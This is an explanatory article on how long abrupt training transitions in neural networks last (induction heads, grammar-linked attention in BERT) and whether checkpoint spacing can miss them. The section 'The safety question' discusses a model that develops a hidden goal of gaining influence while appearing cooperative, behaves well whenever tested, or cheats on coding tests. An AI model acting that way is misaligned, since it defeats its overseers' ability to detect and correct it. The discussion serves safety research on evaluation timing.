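# How many training steps abrupt changes in neural networks take, and whether checkpoints can miss them

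## What the duration of a training transition means

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, over many thousands of small updates. Networks learn much of what they know gradually, but some abilities and habits appear over a short stretch of training. For example, a language model begins to copy patterns from earlier in a text, a small network that had only memorised its arithmetic exercises begins to solve new ones, or a model that practises coding tasks begins to cheat on the tests. Researchers call such a change a transition or phase transition, and published training curves show roughly how long several of them took.

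The duration of a transition matters mainly relative to the interval between saves or tests of the model. If the whole transition happens within one interval, the record covers the network before and after the change but not during it. Some arguments about the safety of AI systems rely on being able to examine those intermediate states.

### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

A training step is one update of the network's weights. The training program draws a batch of examples, runs the network on them, measures the error and moves each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce it. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the error, called the loss, measures how poorly the model predicted each next token.

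Language models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the data, the model predicts the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers or acts out whole episodes of a task. Each of these outputs is called a rollout. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, and the updates make high-reward outputs more likely.

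*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the length of each training stage for one small model, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI. The experiment started from a copy of the model that had already completed 1,907,359 pretraining steps. The later stages took 23,852 updates on further text, 13,466 on example answers, 2,905 on pairs of better and worse answers, and then 2,604 steps in each of two rounds of reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement-learning step covered 16 responses to each of 48 prompts and included two updates of the weights, so each round had 5,208 updates. Not all papers count steps the same way, so the same number of steps can mean twice as many updates in one paper as in another.

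A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Evaluation is separate from saving and means running the model, or a saved copy of it, on a set of tasks and recording the results. It can happen long after training has ended. The evaluation interval is the amount of training between one tested point and the next. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released sixteen language models with 154 checkpoints of each, saved at the start, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

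### Delay, onset and width

Take an invented network whose score on some test follows an S-shaped curve:

score at step t = 100% / (1 + e^(−(t − 920)/9.1))

For hundreds of steps the score is practically zero. It reaches 1% around step 880, 10% at step 900, 50% at step 920, 90% at step 940 and 99% around step 960. The delay is the number of steps before the transition starts, here 900. The width is the number of steps the transition takes to go from 10% to 90% of the total change, here 40.

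The onset is the step at which the score first crosses a stated threshold, so an onset means little without its threshold. On this curve, the onset is step 878 for a threshold of 1%, step 900 for 10% and step 920 for 50%. The width is even more sensitive to the choice of thresholds. The same curve is 84 steps wide from 1% to 99%, more than double its width from 10% to 90%.

If the same curve started at step 90,000, the delay would be a hundred times longer, but a tester would still have only 40 steps in which to observe the network partway through the transition. A report that an ability "appeared after 90,000 steps" gives the delay but does not give the width.

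Real networks show the same independence. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models and tracked their induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A larger batch brought the onset after fewer updates, with no consistent effect on how steeply the measure then rose. More repetition of word pairs in the training text did the reverse: it made the rise steeper and left the onset about where it was. (Steepness is not quite width, since more repetition also raised the level at which the measure ended up.)

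### From steps to tokens to a share of the run

Work on pretraining often counts tokens instead of steps. With a fixed batch the conversion is multiplication:

tokens = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

Each Pythia step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the whole run used about 300 billion. In that run, the invented transition would have a delay of 1.9 billion tokens and a width of 40 updates, which is 84 million tokens or about 0.03% of the training. The same width can therefore seem long or short depending on the unit used to report it.

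Larger runs use much larger batches. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) collects the figures for a number of well-known models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives them for a recent pair of Chinese ones. Here is what 40 steps amount to in four runs:

| Run | Tokens per step | Tokens in 40 steps | Share of all training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.1 million | 84 million | 0.03% |
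| GPT-3 175B, at its final batch size | 3.2 million | 128 million | 0.04% |
| Kimi K2 | 67 million | 2.7 billion | 0.02% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at its largest batch size | 94.4 million | 3.8 billion | 0.01% |

The token counts differ by a factor of 45, the shares by less than four.

Most recent developers also change the batch size during the run, usually in jumps, so the number of tokens per step changes within a single run. Google's PaLM 540B used about 1 million tokens a step until step 50,000, 2 million until step 115,000 and 4 million until the end at step 255,000. Halfway through its steps, PaLM had seen only 31% of its tokens, so "halfway through training" is ambiguous. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) documents a run in which the batch size grew 24-fold, from about 1 million tokens to about 25 million. Forty steps cover 42 million tokens near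 the start of that run and a billion near its end.

Multiplying a transition's width in steps by the batch size gives the amount of data it covered, but not how wide it would have been with another batch size. For the average loss, a fairly good rule is that doubling a small batch halves the steps needed to reach a given loss without changing the amount of data needed (*Power Lines*, 2025). The rule fails above a "critical batch size", where extra examples add little to each update. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that this limit starts near zero, grows quickly and then levels off during training. By doubling the batch size twice during a run, they reached a slightly lower loss than a small-batch run did, with 43% fewer steps. This evidence suggests that tokens are a steadier unit than steps.

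Individual transitions need not follow the average loss, however. For the onset of induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula

onset in steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in a sequence. Doubling B brings the onset after 23% fewer steps and 55% more tokens, so neither unit stays fixed. The formula covers the delay only. A width of 40 steps in one run is therefore a loose guide to the width in another, and anyone comparing two published widths needs both batch sizes.

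### What changes, and by which measure

The term "phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics, where it originated. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) defines a phase as a range in which a system's properties change relatively smoothly, and a phase transition as a change of phase when some control variable, such as temperature, changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies the idea by analogy, with training time in place of temperature. In that study, several statistics of a tiny model's output, including vocabulary and word length, shifted together between steps 230 and 250. The analogy is loose, because a physicist can hold water at 99 degrees and wait for it to settle, but a training run passes through each step only once. Most writers on neural networks use the term in a weaker sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside*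 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to qualitative shifts in general, without assuming that the shifts are discontinuous or that behaviour and internal structure change together. This weaker sense is the relevant one for measuring durations, because a discontinuous change would have no duration to measure.

The measured duration of a transition depends on the metric as well as the network. Suppose a model's accuracy on single tokens rises linearly from 0 to 100% over 1,000 steps, and a test counts an answer as right only if all ten of its tokens are right. Single-token accuracy takes 800 steps to climb from 10% to 90%. The whole-answer score is the tenth power of the token accuracy (if errors are independent), so it covers the same range in 195 steps, even though the weights are the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a test reports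 only whether a smoothly improving score has passed a threshold, so gradual improvement appears as a sudden jump. This explains some reported jumps but probably not all of them, since Barez and colleagues point to sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations during single runs.

Behaviour can also lag behind the network's internal structure. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), small networks learned parts of the eventual solution, such as the carry digits of binary addition, during long periods when the loss hardly fell. Ablation experiments, which disable a component and measure the damage, confirmed that the solution depended on these parts. Performance barely improved until all of them were in place. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) makes the general point that a model's behaviour can express less than what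 is already available inside it. So a behavioural transition 40 steps wide may be the end of an internal change that took thousands of steps. A sharp overall change can even be the sum of gradual changes in many components.

### The safety question

If training gives a model a dangerous goal, such as gaining influence while appearing cooperative, tests can expose the goal early only if someone measures the model while the goal is still developing. One reassuring argument is that networks change by small updates, so the model would first pursue the goal clumsily or hide it badly, and tests would expose it then. Even if these cruder stages exist, they could fall between measurements.

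Transitions always have intermediate stages in the sense that one lasting 40 steps passes through about 40 intermediate sets of weights. Training overwrites each set unless someone saves it, and a saved set helps only if someone tests it for the relevant behavior. It is also uncertain whether any of the 40 would look partly dangerous to a tester.

Widely spaced checkpoints can show that a change happened without showing how long it took. If the invented network is tested every 250 steps, it scores zero at step 750 and practically 100% at step 1,000. The tester learns of the change 60 steps after the score passed 90%, but has no intermediate result. Tests every 25 steps would have found scores of 10%, 63% and 96%; the chance of catching intermediate scores depends on the width of the change relative to the interval between tests. Pythia's saved checkpoints contain a real example. *A phase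 diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that at step 256, almost none of the internal states in the deeper layers of the 1.4-billion-parameter model belonged to what the paper calls the working phase, while at step 512 the vast majority did. Those two checkpoints can't show whether the change took 200 steps or five.

Developers can still act if their checkpoints miss only the middle of a transition. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure in which developers set an acceptable range for a quantity in advance, monitor it at checkpoints, return to an earlier checkpoint when the quantity leaves that range, and test again after resuming with changed settings. The procedure does not require a checkpoint from the middle of the transition, though they know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

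Tests can miss a change entirely if it happens after the last one, for instance when the last test is at step 875 and the release is at step 1,000. They can also miss it if the behaviour appears and vanishes between two tests, or if they measure something else. If a habit stays visible, such as cheating on coding tests, wide gaps between measurements delay detection and waste some training. The hardest case is a model that, once it has the dangerous goal, behaves well whenever someone tests it. Its behaviour gives the goal away only during the clumsy stages of the transition, so the reassuring argument depends entirely on testing the model during those stages.

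Internal measurements might lengthen the window if the structure behind a behaviour forms well before the behaviour appears. But Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the demonstrations so far are retrospective. Researchers identified the finished mechanism at the end of training, then traced it back through the saved checkpoints. A developer watching a live run would have to know what to look for before the mechanism had formed.

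## Induction heads in language-model pretraining

The formation of induction heads is one of the most closely studied transitions in pretraining. Before they form, a model's predictions largely stop improving after the first fifty or so tokens of a text, but afterward they keep improving for hundreds more because the model can reuse patterns from earlier in the text. Researchers have good measurements of when in training this happens, but how long it takes is much less certain, mainly because they saved checkpoints of the larger models so rarely.

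### How the circuit works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a text in a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a list of numbers that at first represents only the token at that position, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, then copies information from each in proportion to its weight. A head "attends to" a position when it puts much of its weight there.

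An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer. Take the text "Quill Varga opened the shop. By noon Quill", and treat each word as one token. The circuit predicts "Varga" in four steps, following the breakdown by Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*:

1. At "Varga", the earlier head attends to the position just before it, which holds "Quill".
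2. That head copies "Quill" into the list of numbers at "Varga", in a part separate from the one that represents "Varga" itself.
3. At the second "Quill", the induction head compares the current token with the copied tokens at earlier positions. The copy at "Varga" matches, so the head attends to "Varga".
4. The induction head copies "Varga" to the output, which raises the probability of "Varga" as the next token.

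The steps are the same whatever the two words are, so the circuit can complete a name that never occurred in the training data. It needs at least two layers because step 3 uses the output of step 2.

### Two scores

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked the circuit through training using one score for the heads and another for the model's predictions.

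The prefix-matching score measures how much a head attends to the token that came right after the current token's earlier occurrence. The tester feeds the model a string of random tokens twice in a row and averages the weight that the head puts on that token across the second copy. The tokens are random so that associations the model learned in training can't help. With a string of 50 tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.01, and a perfect induction head would score 1.

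The in-context learning score compares the model's loss at two places in a text:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 500 − average loss at token 50

The result is negative when the model predicts better later in the text, and researchers usually quote the size of the drop in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. A drop of 0.15 nats corresponds to a factor of 1.16. Positions 50 and 500 were chosen somewhat arbitrarily, but other pairs led to the same conclusions.

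### The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers with one to forty layers and up to 13 billion parameters. In the standard models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score moved from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a window they estimated at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. The average loss also had a visible bump there, but otherwise fell more and more slowly.

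On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

For the large models, the window lies about 1–2% of the way through training. That implies runs of around 250 billion tokens, of which the window takes up about 1%. The small models trained on only 10 billion tokens, so the same window would cover a quarter of their training.

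The saved snapshots limit how precisely these figures measure the width of the transition, and the snapshots differed greatly between the two groups of models. One step covered about 1.05 million tokens in both groups, at least up to step 2,048.

| | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4 to 40 |
| Snapshots of each model | 200 | 14 or 15 |
| When saved | Every 50 steps | Each time the step number doubled, from 32 to 131,072, plus one or two at the end |
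| Gap between snapshots near the window | 52 million tokens | At least 2.1 billion tokens |
| Snapshots inside the window | About 48 | One at most |

The full-scale models have consecutive snapshots at steps 2,048 and 4,096. The first comes after 2.15 billion tokens and the second after 4.3 billion, except in the two largest models, which had switched to larger batches by then. The end of the published window is twice its beginning, and each snapshot's step number is likewise twice the previous one. If the whole change fell between steps 2,048 and 4,096, the snapshots would look the same whether it took 20 steps or 2,000. Olsson and colleagues note that having so few snapshots makes the shape of these curves harder to judge. For a large model, the published window is therefore closer to an upper limit on how long the change took than to a measurement of it.

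The small models have enough snapshots to measure the width of the transition, but the paper gives no 10%-to-90% width for any single model. It does give an earlier range for the group, about 1 to 3 billion tokens, or roughly steps 950 to 2,900. The training program changed the weight decay setting at step 4,750, close to 5 billion tokens, and the paper describes that step as well past the transition, which supports the earlier range. Because the range covers a dozen models, from the earliest start to the latest finish, each model's own transition was probably narrower than 2,000 steps, though how much narrower is unknown.

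The agreement among the 34 models is also slightly weaker evidence than agreement among 34 independent runs would be, because each model was trained only once and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same change. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose during the first 1.5 billion tokens. In the small models, this warm-up overlapped with the transition and may have affected its timing.

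### Predicting when the transition starts

Later experiments varied the training settings on purpose. Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula for the onset appears above, trained two-layer models of 50 million parameters with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. (The context is the length of each training sequence.) They added models of 125 and 350 million parameters and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. To each curve of prefix-matching scores they fitted three straight lines, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and took the first bend as the onset. Three runs with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed an induction head, which left 35 models for the fit. The formula divides a constant, e^13.26 or about 574,000, by (batch size)^0.37 × (context length)^0.62. For Pythia's settings of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the calculation runs:

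1,024^0.37 ≈ 13.0

2,048^0.62 ≈ 113

574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390 steps

At 2.1 million tokens a step, 390 steps is about 820 million tokens. An earlier version of the paper gave the constant as 750,000, which with the same exponents would give about 510 steps, but the fitted exponent supports the lower figure. That figure is itself sensitive to rounding, since using the coefficients to four decimal places gives 409 steps instead of 390. A refit on six of the settings, each with three random starting points, produced a larger constant of about 759,000 but also a steeper effect of batch size, and it predicts about 330 steps. A reasonable estimate is 330 to 410 steps.

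The formula's predicted onsets correlate with the observed onsets at 0.986 when both are measured in tokens. This correlation overstates the fit, because tokens per step is a factor in both quantities and ranged from about 500 to 2 million across the runs. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula on 28 models and predicted the onset for the other seven. Over five such rounds, the formula accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variation in the onset.

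Model size had no detectable effect on when the transition starts. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero, though its 95% confidence interval is consistent with a model a hundred times larger starting about 1.8 times earlier or later. All the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from Pythia, whose checkpoints near the predicted onset are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. Gaps that wide could easily hide a modest effect of size. Aoyama and colleagues had no better public models to use, because the first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the transition is probably over.

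The formula is also less accurate for long contexts. In some runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the onset began to come later again at the longest lengths. Aoyama and colleagues speculate that the matching token becomes harder to find among so many others.

The formula does badly when checked against outside models, those of Olsson and colleagues. Their contexts were 8,192 tokens long, so a step of 1.05 million tokens contained 128 sequences. For those settings the formula predicts an onset after about 360 steps, or 370 million tokens. The small models changed at 1 to 3 billion tokens, at least 2.7 times later. The long contexts and the slow warm-up may each explain part of the gap. The warm-up lasted 1.5 billion tokens, compared with about 10 million in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves, though the Pythia models also warmed up slowly. The two papers also defined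 the start of the change differently. Someone planning when to save checkpoints should allow for an onset several times later than predicted.

### What changes the width

Aoyama and colleagues measured the slope of the prefix-matching curve after the onset, in score gained per step. Each increase in context length made the onset earlier and the slope steeper, while larger batches had no consistent effect on the slope.

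The second effect probably comes from repetition, since longer text contains more repeated word pairs. To separate repetition from context length, Aoyama and colleagues held the batch size and context length fixed and chose training passages so that a set proportion contained at least one repeated pair. More repetition steepened the rise, and at the lowest proportion they tried, 30%, no induction head formed.

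Further experiments with artificial text separated how often a token reappears within a passage (frequency) from how often the reappearing token has the same successor as before (reliability). The circuit depends on both, but more than twice as strongly on reliability. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed if the successor was the same at least 30% of the time, but not at 20%. This makes sense because copying the old successor reduces the loss only when that successor tends to return. Training data full of reliable repetition, such as computer code or legal forms, might therefore give a narrower transition than ordinary prose, although the experiments did not test those kinds of text directly.

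If batch size really leaves the slope per step unchanged, doubling the batch would keep the width about the same in steps and double it in tokens, unlike its effect on the delay. Steps would then be the steadier unit for comparing widths between runs. Larger batches also ended with weaker induction heads, so the rise was smaller and may have taken slightly fewer steps.

This conclusion rests on eight batch sizes and fairly coarse checkpoints. Each model had 30 checkpoints, close together at the start and further apart later. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the onset came after about 3,200 steps, when checkpoints were 610 steps apart. With batches of 512 sequences, it came after about 810 steps, when checkpoints were 190 steps apart. In either run, a 50-step rise would have appeared as a gentler slope between two checkpoints. The experiments are good evidence about what makes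 the rise steeper or flatter, but they can't show how few steps the shortest rises take.

The choice of score matters here too. Accuracy at completing repeated random strings rose somewhat later than the prefix-matching score. Accuracy counts a prediction only if the model ranks the correct token first among some 50,000 candidates, so a rise from last place to second doesn't change it. With the largest batch, the model seemed from its accuracy not to have learned the task at all, but the average rank of the correct token improved abruptly.

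### What has to form before the jump

The circuit has several parts, and the visible change may not begin when the first part starts to form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in a two-layer transformer trained on a small puzzle. Each example showed two labelled handwritten characters, then a third character of the same kind as one of them. The network had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between examples, so the network could not memorise them and had to use the ones shown in the current example.

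The network first learned to choose between the two labels it was shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The corresponding change in loss took about 200,000 steps. This is far more than in any of the language models above, but the task, network and training settings differed too much for the number to apply directly to pretraining.

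Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the circuit already in place. They overwrote some of the network's internal values with the correct ones from the first step onward, so only the remaining parts had to learn. In terms of the four steps of the circuit, the results were:

| Supplied from the start | How the loss then fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 steps |
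| Step 1 (attending to the previous token) | Much the same |
| Steps 1 and 2 (also copying that token forward) | Plateau, then a change lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Step 4 (copying the answer to the output) | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Steps 1, 2 and 4 | Almost smoothly |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | Smoothly from the start, with no jump |

They conclude that three components produce the jump: the previous-token head (steps 1 and 2), token matching (step 3) and answer copying (step 4). Each develops smoothly when the other two are already in place. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching.

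Olsson and colleagues had found a related result in language models by changing the architecture so that every head mixes information about the previous token directly into its search. This makes the separate head for steps 1 and 2 unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also went through the transition, and deeper models went through it earlier.

A simple calculation shows why parts that learn smoothly can produce a jump. Singh and colleagues used a model with three vectors, but single numbers are enough. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three components, and let the circuit's performance be their product, with 1 as the target. Training on the squared error then changes a at the rate

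bc × (1 − abc)

and changes b and c in the same way. If all three start at 0.01, the first rate is only about 0.0001, because improving one component hardly helps while the other two barely work. Performance reaches 10% after 98 units of time and 90% just two units later. With one component supplied, the delay drops to 3.5 units, and with two supplied it drops to 0.1. The width stays close to two units in all three cases. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 lengthens the delay to 998 units and again leaves the width at two.

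In this model, dependence between the parts creates the long wait but does not speed up the change itself. The change looks abrupt because it is short compared with the wait. In Singh and colleagues' actual network, however, supplying a component also shortened the change.

The same calculation suggests that someone who measured the components could predict the transition. Each component reaches a strength of 10% after 90 units. Performance reaches 10% eight units later, a gap four times as long as the transition itself.

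Real networks may give much less warning. Reddy trained a similar two-layer network and tracked both attention patterns, the one from step 1 and the one from step 3. They appeared at the moment of the jump. One reason could be the way that attention weights depend on the strengths behind them. In Reddy's simplified version of the circuit, a token with 17 positions to choose from puts this much weight on the previous token:

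e^s / (e^s + 16)

where s is the strength that training adjusts. Raising s from 0 to 1 moves the weight only from 6% to 15%, while raising it from 1 to 4 moves it from 15% to 77%. The strength can therefore grow steadily for a long time while the attention pattern stays nearly flat. A tester would have to measure s itself, and in a full-sized network nobody has a ready-made list of such quantities. Singh and colleagues doubt that the usual internal measures, which track attention patterns over training, would have revealed their three components.

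Reddy's network showed a misleading early sign. Before the jump, accuracy rose slowly as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the example instead of all 32. At the same time, the network began to attend to those labels in general. This looks like a first stage of the circuit, but the jump still occurred when Reddy retrained the simplified version in a form that could not learn to favour labels in general over the items they belonged to. A developer who had noticed the early sign and trained the model to suppress it would not have stopped the induction head from forming.

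## Syntax learning in a masked language model

Reddy's early sign was misleading, but in BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, an internal structure appears shortly before the ability that depends on it. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained copies of BERT and followed how they learned English grammar. Some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, and soon afterward the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. There is fairly good evidence for this order, but poor evidence for how long each change took.

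### Hidden words and grammatical links

The models in the previous section predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked language model instead learns by predicting hidden tokens, which make up 15% of the text, from the words on both sides. In "The tired nurse ___ her coffee", both "nurse" and "coffee" help narrow the missing word down to something like "drank".

Many of the most useful clues to a hidden word are the words grammatically linked to it. Dependency analysis is a standard way to diagram these links. Every word except the main one has a parent, which is the word it modifies or depends on. The parent of "tired" is "nurse", and the parent of both "nurse" and "coffee" is "drank". In a trained BERT, one attention head may put most of its weight between adjectives and their nouns, and another between verbs and their objects, although nobody has taught the model any grammar.

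Chen and colleagues measured this attention pattern on 1,000 newspaper documents with known dependency analyses. For each word, they found the other word that shared the largest attention weight with it in a given head, and checked whether that word was its parent. They used the best head for each type of relation, and the score is the fraction of words whose parents they found this way.

They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". To score a sentence, they hide each token in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens. The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence scores higher. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

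### Two jumps within one drop in the loss

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained three copies of the model from different random starting weights. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or 131,072 tokens in total. The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but the correct figure is 13 billion. Training was scheduled for a million steps, but they analysed only the first 300,000 because not every run stayed numerically stable after that.

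In all three runs the loss went through one steep drop. The attention score shot up at the start of the drop and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy took off during the second part of the drop. Chen and colleagues call the two starting points the structure onset and the capabilities onset, and they locate each at the sharpest upward bend in the curve:

onset = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

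Here f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps (5,000 in the paper's example). Where a checkpoint is missing, they estimate its score from those of the neighbouring checkpoints.

This rule is imprecise for fast changes. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 40% over 1,000 steps, starting at step 20,000. The formula gives 40 points at every t from 16,000 to 20,000, because the score has finished rising by step 21,000. The rule can therefore place a fast jump only to within several thousand steps. It also can't measure the jump's width, because a jump that took only 100 steps would produce the same maximum.

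The paper marks the two onsets on its graphs but gives no step numbers for them in the text. It places the transition well after step 10,000, where the learning-rate warm-up ended, and describes the drop in loss as "spanning 20K-30K timesteps". That could mean the loss dropped from about step 20,000 to about step 30,000, a span of 10,000 steps or 1.3 billion tokens. It could also mean the drop lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. The drop takes up 1–3% of the planned run and contains both onsets, so the gap between them is under 10,000 steps on the first reading and under 30,000 on the second.

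The shorter figure seems more likely. Chen and colleagues compared their runs with MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models, five of which have checkpoints from during training. In those five, the attention score had levelled off by step 20,000, and BLiMP accuracy seems to have risen by then too. Chen and colleagues describe this as only slightly faster than their own runs, which would be odd if the drop in their runs had continued well past step 30,000.

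The paper does not report how many steps either jump takes. It measures the size of the attention jump as the rise over the 5,000 steps after the onset, which suggests that most of the jump happens within about that many steps. It gives no similar indication for the BLiMP jump.

The public MultiBERTs checkpoints are too widely spaced to show when the attention score rose sharply or to show a clear bend in the BLiMP curve, so they can't establish which change came first. Chen and colleagues' own checkpoints have the same problem to a lesser degree. Their models seemed to improve at using short and long stretches of context at the same time, but the researchers note that differences in timing could have fallen between checkpoints.

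### Suppressing and encouraging the pattern

An attention pattern that appears before an ability might still have nothing to do with it. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. They also tried suppressing the pattern for a limited time and then setting λ to zero. These are the averages over three runs:

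| Attention pattern | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. That is a little too strong for grammar in general, since the suppressed models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. Because grammatically linked words are often close together, the penalty also made the models pay much less attention to nearby words of any kind, which could have hurt their grammar by itself. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause might be a structure closely associated with the one they measured.

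The timing evidence is harder to explain away. The jump in grammar still came after the attention jump when researchers shifted the attention jump earlier or later. In the models whose training encouraged the attention pattern, grammar took off before the attention score had finished rising, so the pattern may only need to reach some minimum strength. This would also explain why a stronger pattern did not correlate with better grammar across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models.

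Unexpectedly, after a brief suppression of 3,000 steps, the attention jump came earlier and was larger than in ordinary training. The loss was also slightly lower at step 100,000, but not at step 300,000. Longer suppression made the jump later and smaller, and suppression that lasted long enough prevented it. Lifting the penalty around step 6,000 gave worse results on every measure than lifting it earlier or later. At that point the suppressed models were in the middle of a different transition, apparently learning to use words from further away.

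The best and worst release points are only about 3,000 steps apart. A developer who tested the model every 5,000 steps could unknowingly change a setting in the middle of a transition. The developer could instead use a measurement to decide when to make the change. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) finds that attention in the upper layers can specialise too early and harm pretraining, so it slows that specialisation at first. It lifts the restriction once a score for attention to repeated tokens in the lower layers has stayed at or above 0.005 for three evaluations in a row.

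### Whether the horizontal axis creates the jump

A curve plotted against training steps can look abrupt because the network's weights moved unusually far in each step, even if learning was gradual relative to the distance they moved. The learning rate can't be responsible here, since it peaked at step 10,000 and declined steadily afterward, but other factors also affect how far each update moves the weights.

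Chen and colleagues therefore replotted the loss, the attention score and BLiMP accuracy against three other measures of progress:

- the overall size of the weights
- the straight-line distance between the current weights and the starting weights
- the length of the path that the weights had travelled

The jumps remained on all three axes, which is decent evidence that a burst of unusually large updates did not create them. They also remained with continuous versions of the two scores.

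The path length is the weakest of the three tests, because Chen and colleagues had to estimate it by adding up the straight-line distances between saved checkpoints, which misses any changes of direction in between. If 5,000 updates, each one unit long, went in unrelated directions, the true path would be 5,000 units long but the straight line from start to end only about 71, the square root of 5,000. Real updates are less erratic than that, but the estimate is always too short, and the error probably varies with the spacing of the checkpoints. If the weights changed direction more than usual during the jump, the jump would look more gradual plotted against the true path length than it does in the published graph.

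Changing the axis also adds no measurements. It only moves the existing points left or right, so if most of the jump lies between two neighbouring checkpoints, it still does on the new axis, and its width is just as uncertain.

### Left-to-right models and finer checkpoints

The same order appears in models that predict the next token. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the score for the attention pattern in Pythia models passed their threshold at about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose suddenly immediately after. That token count corresponds to the checkpoint at step 256, and the previous checkpoint is at step 128, so the score crossed the threshold at some point in the 128 steps between them.

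They also trained small two-layer models, in which the pattern rose between 16 and 64 million tokens. At 4 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the rise took about 12,000 steps, with only one checkpoint in between. Suppressing the pattern lowered BLiMP accuracy in these models too, and stronger suppression lowered it further. With the weaker penalty, the pattern appeared briefly and then almost disappeared.

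In the small models, however, BLiMP accuracy began to rise at around 4 million tokens, well before the attention pattern formed. It levelled off at 32 to 64 million tokens and then rose again, and only this later rise fits the sequence that Chen and colleagues describe. Timing also depended on batch size, as it does for induction heads.

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied BERT again in *Attention Head Specialization*, saving checkpoints much more often, every 250 or 500 steps. They trained a four-layer version on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, repeating each set many times. The attention pattern again emerged abruptly when the set was large enough. On smaller sets, the model overfitted early and the pattern did not emerge, however long training continued. This held across an eightfold range of learning rates. Their published curves average several runs, so if the runs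 jumped at different times, the jump looks wider than it was in any single run.

Ordinary pretraining keeps supplying new text, so steps and data grow together, and a jump at some step could partly mean that the model has by then seen enough examples. Catteau and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified attention model. Early in training, a head's alignment m with a useful feature grows exponentially:

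m(t) = m(0) × e^(Ct)

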